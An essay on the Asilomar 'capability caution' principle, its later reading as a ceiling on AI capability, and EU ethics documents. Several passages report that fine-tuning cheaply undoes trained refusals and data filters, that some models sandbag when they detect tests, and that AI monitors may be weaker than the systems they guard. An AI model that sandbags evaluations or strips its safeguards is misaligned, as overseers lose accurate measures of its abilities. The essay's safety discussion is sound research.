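# Capability caution: whether the duty to do no harm sets an upper limit on AI capabilities

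## What it means to limit what AI can do

The phrase "capability caution" entered the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2017 as the title of one of the Asilomar AI Principles. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, developed the principles with the participants of a conference at Asilomar in California. Later writers placed capability caution under the duty to do no harm, and some readers have taken it to mean that people should limit what AI systems are able to do, as well as how they are used. Whether the duty to do no harm supports such a limit is partly a question for moral philosophy, but also for law and engineering, because a limit has little effect if nobody can define or measure it.

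### Capability and use

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training. A developer runs a large body of data, such as text, through the program and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs improve. A model's capability is what it can do if someone tries to make it, whether or not anyone permits or wants it.

A capability limit is a deliberate bound on what an AI model is able to do. It differs from a use restriction, which is a rule or safeguard that leaves the model's abilities as they are and governs only who may use them and for what. Suppose two models are asked to design a dangerous virus, and neither does. The first learned enough biology in training to produce the design, but its developer then trained it to refuse. The second never learned the biology. Anyone who gets around the first model's refusal gets a design, but the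 same method would get nothing of value from the second.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built something close to this pair in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material on dual-use biology (biology with both medical and military applications). Their stricter filter removed every document with two or more terms from a blocklist, a little over 8 per cent of the main training set. The filtered models scored low on questions about biological threats and no worse than the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models, a short further round of training, on text about the removed subject. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) of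 this training, more than ten times as much as models that had received their safeguards only after the main training.

A determined attacker can restore the filtered knowledge, though. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter of O'Brien and colleagues would take less than 100 dollars of computing if the attacker already has a suitable dataset. They also trained models of protein sequences without any viral proteins, then retrained them on the missing material. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, full recovery cost between 47 and 79 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool.

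So a model that never learned how to do something may still be taught to do it. It may be more accurate to measure this sort of capability limit by the data, skill and computing needed to restore the capability. Removing a trained refusal from an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) takes close to nothing. Undoing a filter takes far more computing but still costs little money. When a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, outsiders cannot retrain the model at will, and use restrictions can be much more effective.

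Writers sort these cases differently. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which covers how developers can argue that a system is safe enough, distinguishes the claim that a system could cause serious harm but is restricted from the claim that it could not cause such harm however anyone modified it. It counts trained refusal as support for the second claim. That seems a mistake, at least for open-weight models, if a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can remove the refusal. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, use "capability restrictions" more broadly, to include vetting users and filtering outputs. Their examples show why a narrower term is useful. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2, which made the model worse at producing them. Early versions of Stable Diffusion,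 a rival image generator, relied on a safety filter that users could switch off by deleting a few lines of code.

### The duty not to cause harm

Non-maleficence is the duty not to cause harm. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made it one of four principles of medical ethics, alongside respect for autonomy, justice and beneficence (the duty to do good). The Belmont Report, an influential American statement of the late 1970s on research with human subjects, had treated "do no harm" as part of beneficence. Beauchamp and Childress objected that, in ordinary morality, duties not to injure others are distinct from duties to benefit them, and stricter (quoted in *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*).

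Della Croce (2023) points out in *Epistemic Injustice and Nonmaleficence* that non-maleficence is the only one of the four principles that tells physicians to refrain from something, whereas beneficence requires them to act, including to prevent or remove harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* adds that rules against harming bind us impartially towards everyone and give moral reasons for legal prohibitions, which rules of beneficence rarely do. A company that declines to build a dangerous system is refraining from harm, while a government that stops others from building one is preventing it, and it is not obvious that the same principle can justify both.

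A person can breach the duty of non-maleficence without intending harm. As Della Croce explains, Beauchamp and Childress hold that the duty covers imposing risks of harm as well as inflicting harm, and that it requires the care a reasonable and prudent person would take. Someone can fall short of this standard by imposing an unreasonable risk knowingly or by failing to notice it, so a physician may breach the duty without having foreseen any harm. If the principle carries over to AI, a developer who releases a model without finding out what it can do might also breach it.

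The duty is also not absolute. A surgeon who amputates a leg harms the patient in one sense, because the patient loses a limb, but does the patient no wrong if there is consent and a good medical reason. Philosophers call such a duty prima facie. *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions* explains that a prima facie duty holds unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger obligation. *Teaching seven principles for public health ethics* gives an example closer to a rule for a whole society: a ban on smoking in public places may harm individual smokers and yet prevent greater harms. Anyone who appeals to non-maleficence therefore has to say what the harm is and what obligations or benefits weigh against it.

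*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) applies the principle of non-maleficence to AI and keeps the qualification that the harm must be unjustified. The use of a system should not cause unjustified harm to the people it affects. The paper's worked example is an imaginary driverless taxi service in a city centre. The service is assessed on its route, among its passengers and the pedestrians around it, and the vehicle's abilities matter only so far as they affect that assessment. One can accept non-maleficence in this form without having a view on how capable AI in general should become.

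### Three meanings of one phrase

As originally worded, capability caution is advice about belief. The principle is that, because there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" (quoted in Conn, 2017, *How Smart Can AI Get?*). A pension fund or defence ministry that plans for the next thirty years assuming that AI will never outdo a competent office worker ignores this advice, even if it never builds an AI system. A laboratory can follow the advice while building the most powerful system it can, as long as it assumes nothing about where progress will stop.

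Other readers interpret the phrase as a rule that each system should have no more ability than its task needs. A program that books hospital appointments doesn't need to be able to write malicious software, so under this rule its makers should ensure that it can't. The rule doesn't limit how capable the most capable system can be, since some tasks, such as searching for new drugs, may need a great deal of ability.

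The most ambitious reading is that AI capabilities should be capped for everyone, whatever the task and however good the purpose. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) allows for this reading by listing the Asilomar principle under non-maleficence and describing it as a need for "caution" around the upper limits themselves.

The view that AI has no natural limit and the view that the law should impose one are logically independent, or nearly so. A legal ceiling would be unnecessary if AI were certain to level off by itself at a harmless point, so anyone who proposes a ceiling must at least doubt that this will happen. But that doubt does not commit anyone to supporting a ceiling, since a person can think that AI has no natural stopping point and welcome it.

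### Forms that a general limit can take

A government, or a group of companies acting together, that wants a limit binding everyone could choose a fixed ceiling, a conditional limit or a pace limit. A fixed ceiling is a level of capability, or of some measurable proxy for it, that nobody may exceed until the rule itself changes. It leaves open what evidence would justify raising the level. A conditional limit stops development or release at a given level unless stated safeguards are in place. It leaves open which safeguards are good enough and who decides, and it need not set a highest level as long as the safeguards keep up with capability. A pace limit slows the growth of capability without setting a maximum, so it leaves open where the growth will end.

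Suppose tests show that a new model can help a novice make a biological weapon, but its developer has safeguards that make such misuse practically impossible. If the model exceeds a fixed ceiling, the developer must stop despite the safeguards. Under a conditional limit, the developer may continue. Under a pace limit, whether the developer may continue depends on how much more capable the model is than its predecessor and how soon it follows. A pause of set length works like a fixed ceiling at the present level while it lasts, but because it ends on a set date, its effect over a decade, if any, is on pace.

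### Compute and tests

Proposals for a general limit are mostly aimed at frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Which models count as frontier therefore changes as capabilities improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. An ability that only frontier models have this year may be available in an open-weight model next year.

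To apply a limit, somebody has to measure something, and the usual candidate is training compute: the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind that computers perform on numbers with a decimal point. (The similar abbreviation FLOPS often means operations per second, which is a measure of a chip's speed and not of the size of a training run.) A common rule of thumb for language models is

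training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Training a model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, about two to produce an output and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. By this estimate, training one of O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is small compared with frontier training runs.

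Compute serves as a stand-in for capability because, among models built by similar methods, those trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and because developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Compute also depends on physical hardware. Anderljung and Hazell list it among the resources that AI development requires, along with data, talent and algorithmic insights, and they see room for intervention where the necessary hardware is hard to obtain. They think attempts to restrict access to insights are likely to be blunt.

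The protein models of Maiwald and colleagues show both why limiting training compute makes sense and where it is weak. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so compute rose with size. One test compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory measurements. Between the smallest model, with 8 million parameters, and the largest, the correlation rose by about 0.23 for non-viral proteins, with or without the filter. For viral proteins, it rose by about 0.20 in the unfiltered models but only 0.07 in the filtered ones. More compute generally brought more ability, but two models with the same compute could differ widely in the one ability the filter was meant to suppress. Teaching that ability back to the largest model took at most 24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. By the rule of thumb, this is less than 0.5% of the compute used in its original training, so it would barely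 count towards a ceiling on total training compute.

The link between compute and capability also weakens over time. Algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given quantity of compute produces, rises as methods improve, so a fixed FLOP limit allows increasingly capable models.

Capability has to be measured by tests, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. O'Brien and colleagues relied mainly on multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing alone gets a quarter of the answers right. The questions cover harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for the dangerous kind. Casper and colleagues call for tests closer to the real concern, including uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could do without it, and trials in which evaluators deliberately retrain an open-weight model for harm before its release. The retraining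 trials fit the definition of capability as what a system can do if someone tries. A high score on any of these tests is good evidence of an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because the testers may have failed to bring it out. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and may then perform below their real level, which researchers call sandbagging. A limit based on test results therefore needs rules about who the testers are and how hard they must try.

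## How "capability caution" entered AI ethics and changed its meaning, 2017 to 2020

Many people had to agree on Principle 19, which probably explains some of its wording. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure. Staff of the institute read reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and condensed the many opinions in them on how to manage the technology into a draft list. They then surveyed the people due to attend the conference and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, in January 2017, small groups discussed the draft and in several cases produced competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then polled all the participants on every version. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90 per cent of participants.

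A threshold that high favours statements that people can accept for different reasons. Principle 19 begins "There being no consensus", and Conn described the disagreement when she wrote about the principle for the institute a month later. Some experts expected AI at or above the human level within a couple of decades, and others thought nobody would ever build it. Both groups could accept a warning against "strong assumptions" about upper limits, but they could hardly have agreed on where the limits lay, let alone on whether to impose one.

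The participants' agreement also doesn't show that everyone with a stake in AI agrees. Blue and Hogan, two Canadian scholars, argue that the Asilomar principles need critical examination, partly because so many of their signatories are wealthy and powerful. They note that people often cite the Asilomar model, which scientists first used for biotechnology, as a successful way to build expert consensus and contain public controversy.

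Principle 19 is the first of five "Longer-term Issues" in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), and the other four are more practical. Under principles 20 and 21, people should plan for advanced AI with care that matches its importance and reduce its risks in proportion to their expected impact. Principle 22 concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and each improved version does the same. Systems built to do this, or to copy themselves, in a way that could make them rapidly better or more numerous "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Under principle 23, superintelligence (AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) should be developed only to serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit all humanity.

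Of these, principle 22 comes closest to a capability limit. A strict reader may conclude from it that nobody should build a self-improving system unless somebody knows how to control it, which would make the principle a conditional limit. But the text doesn't specify what developers should do when nobody knows how, and the principle applies to a system because of how it might grow, not because of any level of ability it has reached. Even so, principle 22 supports a limit better than principle 19 does. Principle 23 is written on the assumption that somebody may develop superintelligence, and it restricts only the purpose.

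### What the signatories took it to mean

Conn reports the views of five AI researchers who had signed the principles. All five broadly agreed that nobody should assume an upper limit, but their reasons had little in common.

Stefano Ermon of Stanford University and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville both favored caution. Ermon observed that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined the present, and recommended modesty about the future. Yampolskiy compared AI safety with cryptography, where designers assume the worst case by default. He said people should likewise assume that AI will become "maximally capable" and prepare for that, and that they will still be in great shape if they turn out to be wrong.

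Conn explains the principle in a similar way, saying that it is safer to assume AI has no upper limits until there is concrete evidence of what it can achieve. This goes further than the principle, which advises against strong assumptions about upper limits, because the belief that there are none is itself a strong assumption. Conn's advice makes more sense as a rule for planning, in the way that an engineer may design a bridge for the heaviest lorry that could ever cross it without believing that such a lorry will come.

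Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the principle as a scientist, since he opposes unjustified assumptions about anything, but it bothered him because he thought it implied that AI might very soon exceed human-level general intelligence. He called this a distraction from larger and nearer problems. He was more worried about job loss and about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill people than about a system deciding to do so by itself. The principle contains no date, so "very soon" is Weld's inference. His objection still reveals a gap in Yampolskiy's argument. Preparing for the worst case takes money and attention, and if these are diverted from more probable harms, people will be less prepared for those harms.

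Guruduth Banavar, a vice president at IBM Research, supported the principle for nearly the opposite reason. He described intelligence as processing information from all possible sources to predict the future and adapt to it, and he thought it entirely possible that machines could do this. He said people should avoid assuming upper limits because "I don't want artificial limits on how advanced AI can be". Strictly, this doesn't follow, because a wish that nobody should hold AI back is not evidence of how far it can go. Perhaps he meant that a false belief in a limit can hold AI back if it leads funders and researchers to give up too early. Within one sentence, he moved from limits that people believe in to limits that people impose, and later writers made the same move in the other direction.

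Francesca Rossi, also of IBM, said she favored AI that augments human intelligence, not AI that replaces it. She said of people and AI systems working together to make better decisions and solve problems, "I don't see any upper limit to that". Her remark was about this kind of collaboration, while the principle covers all AI capabilities.

None of the five understood capability caution as a proposal to limit AI, and Banavar valued it as a protection against limits.

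### Designing for the most awkward possibility

The researcher Anders Sandberg defended the principle more fully in *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness*, a reply to the institute's discussion. He argues that careful designers should generally design for the most awkward possibility rather than assume the most reassuring one. For example, someone inventing a code should not assume that the enemy is stupid and has few resources, and someone testing a new explosive should stand as far away as possible.

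Which assumption is cautious depends on what one is planning for. People planning a project usually worry that nothing will work, so a cautious plan allows for delays and failures. People concerned with safety worry that AI will succeed radically and soon, and that everybody will have to deal with the consequences. It is therefore reckless to assume in a safety plan that AI will disappoint, though the same assumption is cautious in a business plan.

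Sandberg argued from the size of the possible loss, without claiming that radical success was likely. He granted that the wild dreams in the history of AI had rarely come true. But hedge funds run by software that outsmarts human traders, automated engineering in anybody's hands and large-scale identity theft could do unacceptable damage, even if one does not think humanity's survival is at stake. He accepted that people may ignore some risks as too improbable, but argued that they need good reasons to think them improbable, and that uncertainty alone is not one.

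Sandberg also took the principle to mean that people should not assume the limits are very high, any more than they should assume they are low. Problem-solving systems might be unable to handle more than about seven things at once, which would limit the depth of their insights. Manipulating people well might be impossible at any level of intelligence. He did not think these possibilities justified complacency, but he concluded that nobody should count on very clever AI as a solution, for instance to monitor another AI system. A safety plan should allow for the possibility that the dangerous system is very capable and the one guarding it is not.

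This is closer to the wording of principle 19 than Conn's explanation is, and it has more consequences for policy. Sandberg thought that when something bad might happen, people should try to prevent it or at least monitor the situation. Prevention could include a limit on capability, but monitoring does not require one, and he did not choose between them.

### From 47 principles to five

The phrase reached European ethics in 2018 through AI4People, an initiative of the institute Atomium-EISMD that aimed to describe a "Good AI Society". The philosopher Luciano Floridi chaired its scientific committee of twelve experts, and Josh Cowls was its rapporteur. In June, Cowls and Floridi used the phrase in a section heading of *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, "Non-maleficence: privacy, security and 'capability caution'". Floridi and colleagues repeated the heading and almost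 all of the text under it in the AI4People paper that November.

By 2018 many organisations had published ethical principles for AI. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) worry that similar lists are redundant and different lists are confusing. At worst, a "market for principles" would let companies and others shop for the list they like best. Floridi and Cowls wanted to find out whether one short list could replace the existing ones.

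They chose documents that were at most three years old, dealt with AI's effect on society as a whole rather than on one industry, and came from reputable organisations of at least national scope. For the June paper they used five: the Asilomar principles, the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, a treatise on ethical design from the engineers' association IEEE, a statement by a European Commission advisory group on ethics, and the principles in a House of Lords report. These gave 44 principles in total. For the November paper they added the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies, researchers and civil society groups, which brought the total to 47.

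The authors counted 18 of the 23 Asilomar principles and three of the Partnership's eight tenets. They left out the first five Asilomar principles, listed under "Research Issues", because they considered them specific to the practicalities of AI development. One of those five is race avoidance, which says that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

Next they compared the 47 principles with the four principles of medical ethics. They found a large overlap but thought something was missing, so they added a fifth principle, explicability. It combines intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). They argue that the other four principles depend on it, since nobody can judge whether a system does harm without some understanding of what it is doing. They claim that the five principles together capture the meaning of all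 47.

This last claim is hard to check because Floridi and Cowls provide a table that marks which of the five principles occur in each document, but not where each of the 47 principles went. Most are easy to guess. Asilomar's "Shared Prosperity" belongs under justice and its "Failure Transparency" under explicability. Principle 19 is harder to place because it concerns what people should assume about AI's future, while the five principles concern how people should build and use AI. The scheme had to accommodate every principle but had no obvious place for advice about forecasting, so non-maleficence may have been the least bad fit.

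A better justification, which neither paper gives, starts from Beauchamp and Childress's view that a person can breach the duty not to harm by failing to notice a risk. If they are right, an official who assumes without evidence that AI will stay weak, and so makes no preparations, may also breach it. Capability caution would then belong under non-maleficence, as the part of due care that applies to forecasts. It would require people to investigate and prepare, and whether they must also limit AI's capabilities would depend on what they find.

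### What the shortened quotation left out

Under the heading, Cowls and Floridi wrote that the Asilomar principles cite the threats of an AI arms race and of recursive self-improvement, as well as the need for "caution" around "upper limits on future AI capabilities". The November paper has the same words. "Caution" comes from the title of principle 19, and the longer quotation comes from the end of its sentence. Cowls and Floridi joined the two with their own word, "around", and left out the middle of the sentence, where the participants at Asilomar had named "strong assumptions" as the thing to be cautious about.

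Without those words, the phrase has at least three possible meanings. It could still mean caution about claiming that AI has upper limits, which is what the participants agreed to. It could also mean caution as AI approaches its upper limits, or caution in deciding what those limits should be. Readers who know the original will probably choose the first meaning, but others have no particular reason to.

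The surrounding text makes the first meaning less likely. The quotation appears beside two threats, as an example of how the documents stress "avoiding the misuse of AI technologies". A mistaken forecast is not a misuse of AI, so readers will look for something that people might do with AI capabilities, such as letting them grow too far. The next sentence in the November paper adds that the Partnership on AI "similarly" wants AI to operate "within secure constraints", which implies that capability caution is also a demand for constraints.

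Nothing suggests that the authors intended this, and they shortened the other two Asilomar principles just as drastically. Principle 18 is titled "AI Arms Race", but its text covers only lethal autonomous weapons. Principle 22 calls for control measures on a certain type of system, but the papers present it as a threat. The authors were fitting three principles into one sentence and seem to have relied mainly on the titles. The meaning of Principle 19 changed most because its title gives the least idea of its content.

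They also acknowledged that the documents they had collected did not make clear whether non-maleficence required developers or the technology to refrain from harm ("Frankenstein or his monster", as they put it), or whether the harm in question was accidental or deliberate. They decided that these distinctions made little difference, since the point was to prevent harm from either source. Principle 19, however, is addressed to anyone whose plans depend on how capable AI will become, rather than to developers or the technology.

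### What AI4People recommended

None of the 20 recommendations that Floridi and colleagues make to governments and others limits AI capability, though one would expect to find an upper limit there if they had wanted one. The closest is the second, to assess, with public participation, which tasks and decisions people should not delegate to AI systems. That would lead to restrictions on how AI is used, without making it less capable. For example, a court might decide that no machine may sentence a defendant.

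The ninth recommendation is for a European Union agency to evaluate and supervise AI products, perhaps modelled on the European Medicines Agency, with monitoring after release. Such an agency might refuse a product because its capabilities made it too dangerous, which would resemble a conditional limit. But the recommendation mentions no level of capability, and a medicines regulator judges each drug for its intended purpose rather than deciding how powerful drugs in general may become. Other recommendations would promote AI development, including the thirteenth, for increased funding of European AI research, and the sixteenth, for special zones with lighter regulation where developers could test their systems.

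The paper also warns at some length against using AI too little. Fear, ignorance, misplaced concern or overreaction could keep a society from realising the benefits of AI, for example through heavy-handed regulation, low investment or a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. The paper calls these losses opportunity costs and says they typically result from good intentions. A general ceiling on capability could cause such losses, though they would be worthwhile if the ceiling averted a large enough danger.

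In discussing work, the authors worry less about the loss of old skills than about how fast those skills lose their value and how unequally the burden falls. Their suggestions include careful study and possibly a universal basic income, but not slowing down AI.

Rossi's authorship also suggests, though only weakly, that the paper was not calling for a limit on AI capabilities in general. In February 2017 she said she saw no upper limit to what AI could do in augmenting people, and 21 months later she was one of the paper's 13 authors. But she may have overlooked a phrase in the paper, and her earlier remark covered only one kind of AI. The recommendations are better evidence, and they show fairly clearly that the AI4People committee was not proposing a ceiling.

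### The heading without the sentence

Floridi and Cowls published a shorter version of their framework in 2019. The heading on non-maleficence still includes "capability caution", but the words about upper limits are gone. The passage now mentions the arms race, recursive self-improvement and the Partnership's "secure constraints", but it doesn't explain what capability caution means. Readers who first encountered the term there had to guess its meaning from context, and the only constraints mentioned were the Partnership's.

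The article gives no reason for the cut, which may have been made only for length. Its authors may also have lost patience with speculation about superintelligent machines, because elsewhere in the article they are scornful of the idea of machine minds. They take their definition of AI from the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the field's founding document, which describes AI as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. They insist that such behavior does not show that the machine is intelligent or thinks, and they call that inference a fallacy that "smacks of superstition". A dishwasher, for example, may clean dishes better than a person does without needing any intelligence.

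But this argument is about what goes on inside a machine, while principle 19 is about what machines will be able to do. The dishwasher outperforms people without thinking. If AI consists of "engineered outcomes and actions", as Floridi and Cowls say, then a system could in principle surpass people at every task and still not think by their standards. So someone could fully accept their view of machine minds and still not know where AI capabilities will stop. If they dropped the sentence because they thought it depended on machines thinking, they were mistaken.

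Elsewhere in the article, they note that people dispute the meaning of each principle and often use similar terms to mean different things. By then, "capability caution" had also come to mean different things.

### What later writers made of it

Cawthorne and Robbins-van Wynsberghe (2020) gave the phrase a definition in *An Ethical Framework for the Design, Development, Implementation, and Assessment of Drones*. They adopted the five principles for drones that would carry items such as blood samples between hospitals. Citing Floridi and colleagues, they defined capability caution as "careful definition of the upper limits of technological capabilities", together with a requirement that people build and run the technology "within secure constraints".

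The definition joins two quotations from consecutive sentences of the AI4People paper, one from Asilomar and one from the Partnership on AI. It also reverses the original advice, because the participants at Asilomar had agreed not to make strong assumptions about where the limits are, and engineers were now supposed to define them. The subject also changed from the future of AI as a whole to the abilities of one machine, which should have no more of them than its task requires. This is a sensible enough design rule, but neither the Asilomar principles nor the AI4People paper contains it.

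Other writers adopted the framework without the phrase "capability caution". Mirbabaie, Hofeditz and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in hospitals*, used the four medical principles and explicability to categorize the ethical research they reviewed. They describe non-maleficence as avoiding harm to the people involved, such as patients and physicians, and do not mention upper limits on AI capabilities when setting out their categories. This omission is natural in a study of hospitals. Two papers are too few to show which treatment was more common.

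Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) provide better evidence of what people meant by harm. They collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, including the Asilomar principles and the AI4People paper, which Vayena co-wrote, and sorted the contents under eleven broad principles. Non-maleficence appeared in 60 of the documents and beneficence in 41. The guidelines mainly described harm as discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. Less often, they mentioned loss of trust or skills, damage to infrastructure, or the risk that technical progress might outpace regulation.

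The remedies in the guidelines match these harms. Jobin and colleagues list built-in checks on data quality, privacy by design, tests, audits, monitoring and compliance with the law. Most of the documents mention that AI can have good and bad uses or imply that some damage may be unavoidable, in which case people should assess the risk, reduce it and settle who is liable. All of this presupposes that the system exists and that people will use it. The terms the researchers counted under non-maleficence include "precaution" and "non-subversion" (also the title of an Asilomar principle), but not "capability caution".

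The survey counts how many documents mention a principle, which is little evidence of how strictly their writers meant it. Jobin and colleagues found a conflict between guidelines that require avoiding harm in every case and guidelines that weigh risks against benefits. But the remedies they report do not include a general limit on capability, and they probably would have if it had been a common demand in AI ethics by 2019. Non-maleficence was one of the most widely shared principles in the field, but most of those who invoked it did not mean a limit on capability.

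The original wording remained in circulation throughout. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces a resolution in which California's legislature expressed support for all 23 principles as guiding values. The resolution includes the full text of Principle 19, with the phrase "strong assumptions." By that time, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others had signed the principles.

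### Error, compression or extension

In 2018, the AI4People committee shortened Asilomar principle 19 to a phrase with several meanings, one of which was the original. Cawthorne and Robbins-van Wynsberghe then picked another meaning and attributed it to AI4People. This misreads their source, though the error is easy to make. Reading the Asilomar principle as a call for a ceiling on all AI is a larger error of the same kind.

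A misreading can still lead to a good idea, however, and it is a separate question whether one can get from the original principle to a limit by argument. The argument would have to look something like this:

1. Nobody can rule out that AI will become far more capable than it is now.
2. Above some level of capability, AI could cause extremely grave harm.
3. Safeguards and use restrictions would not reliably prevent that harm.
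4. A limit on capability would prevent it, or make it much less likely.
5. The harm avoided would outweigh the benefits given up.
6. Therefore, people should limit the capability of AI.

Principle 19 supplies only the first premise. The signatories all accepted that premise but responded to it differently. Yampolskiy concluded that people should prepare for maximally capable AI, which someone who rejects the third premise could do by building better safeguards. Banavar wanted no artificial limits, so he presumably rejected the second or fifth premise. Weld was more concerned about other harms, some of which AI could cause without becoming much more capable.

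Sandberg's version of the principle supports the argument somewhat more. If people should not assume that AI will be good enough to keep other AI under control, one popular reason for rejecting the third premise is weaker. The third premise could still be false, since there are other kinds of safeguard, and his version has no bearing on whether a limit would work.

Moving from planning for very capable AI to limiting it also changes the consequences of being wrong. Yampolskiy argued for assuming the worst because people lose little if they turn out to be wrong. Leaving aside Weld's objection, that is roughly true of planning, since a government that prepares for very capable AI that never arrives has wasted some money. It is less true of a ceiling, because if AI above the ceiling would have been harmless, everyone has gone without its benefits, which might include medicines. Floridi and colleagues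 warned about this opportunity cost, and anyone who extends the argument for worst-case planning to a ceiling has to account for it.

So defending the extension requires defending the other premises, which need evidence of their own. The Future of Life Institute later came to support a limit. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which would end only when scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports it. Principle 19, published in 2017, required neither safety nor public consent.

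## Precaution and long-term risk in European ethics bodies, 2017 to 2021

On 16 February 2017, a month after the Asilomar conference, the European Parliament adopted a resolution titled *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. It opens with recitals, which give the background to its demands. One recital accepts that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. A later one says that new rules on liability, transparency and accountability "must not affect the process of research, innovation and development in robotics". A capability limit would be hard to reconcile with this later recital, even if one takes the first seriously.

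EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) reports that the resolution passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The European Parliament's own summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives the result as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The majority was comfortable by either count, but the resolution was only a request. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, could refuse it as long as it gave reasons.

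### Control over machines

The resolution is mainly about civil liability, or who has to pay when a robot causes damage. Its clearest limits on the machines themselves restrict autonomy, meaning what a system may do without a person's decision. Like a use restriction, an autonomy limit doesn't change what the system is able to do. For example, the passage on surgical robots requires that a human surgeon always plan the treatment and make the final decision to carry it out. A robot able to perform the whole operation alone would satisfy this rule if a surgeon kept both roles.

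Some of the Parliament's demands could still limit capability indirectly. It considered human control over intelligent machines "at all times" essential. If nobody could control machines above some level of ability, this demand would rule out building them, which amounts to a conditional limit. The Parliament also wanted an AI system's computations to be always reducible to a form that humans can comprehend. That would rule out any method that works well but that nobody can explain. The resolution contains neither conclusion, and the recital on research suggests that its supporters would have resisted both.

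The resolution has an attached voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers, based on the four principles of medical ethics. The code explains non-maleficence as "first, do no harm", so that robots should not harm a human, and it holds humans, not robots, responsible. One of the recitals takes the same view of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Laws for robots, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. The Parliament held that these laws bind designers, producers and operators, because nobody can convert them into machine code. The duty to do no harm therefore falls on engineers and concerns how their robots behave.

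The code also invokes the precautionary principle, the view that serious possible harm can justify protective action before there is proof. Under the code, researchers should anticipate the safety impacts of their work and take proportionate precautions, "while encouraging progress for the benefit of society and the environment". Elsewhere in the resolution, the Parliament applied the principle to choosing areas for experiments with robots and to bringing them to market after "appropriate safety evaluations". The market rule sets a condition on release but no threshold of ability, so it would apply to a robot vacuum cleaner as well as to a machine more intelligent than its makers.

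Under a more specific model licence, designers should fit kill switches and obtain a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before they test a robot in a real environment. They may not deploy a robot without safeguarding the "reversibility" of its operation, meaning that users can undo what it has done. Taken strictly, this would be very demanding, since a surgical robot can't undo an incision. But the requirement concerns a robot's actions rather than its capabilities, and a robot that can undo its actions needs more capability than one that can't.

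The word "cautious" also appears in the recitals, where the Parliament asks for a "gradualist, pragmatic and cautious approach" to future EU initiatives. Its concern there was that regulation might stifle innovation. Its nearest response to the possibility of AI surpassing human intellect was a call for research into long-term risks and opportunities, which is much closer to what the participants at Asilomar had agreed than to a ceiling on AI capabilities.

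### Limits that hold at any level of ability

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) has advised the European Commission on ethics since 1991. It is an independent advisory body of the Commission's president, according to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The EGE set out its views on AI in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*, adopted in March 2018.

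The EGE argues from human dignity. Autonomy, in the ethical sense, is a person's capacity to set rules and goals for themselves. No machine has this capacity, however advanced, so the group thinks "autonomous" is a misnomer for machines and that nobody can shift moral responsibility onto them. Dignity also requires that people be able to intervene in matters that concern human beings, so people must not be managed like objects or data, "even if this is technically conceivable". Decisions about values and final goals cannot be left to machines, "no matter how powerful they are".

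This argument doesn't depend on how capable the machine is. If it is wrong to let a machine decide who goes to prison, it is wrong whether the machine is crude or advanced. One advantage is that the limit won't weaken as AI improves. But the argument gives no reason to keep AI below any level of ability, so people who fear what very capable AI might do need a different argument.

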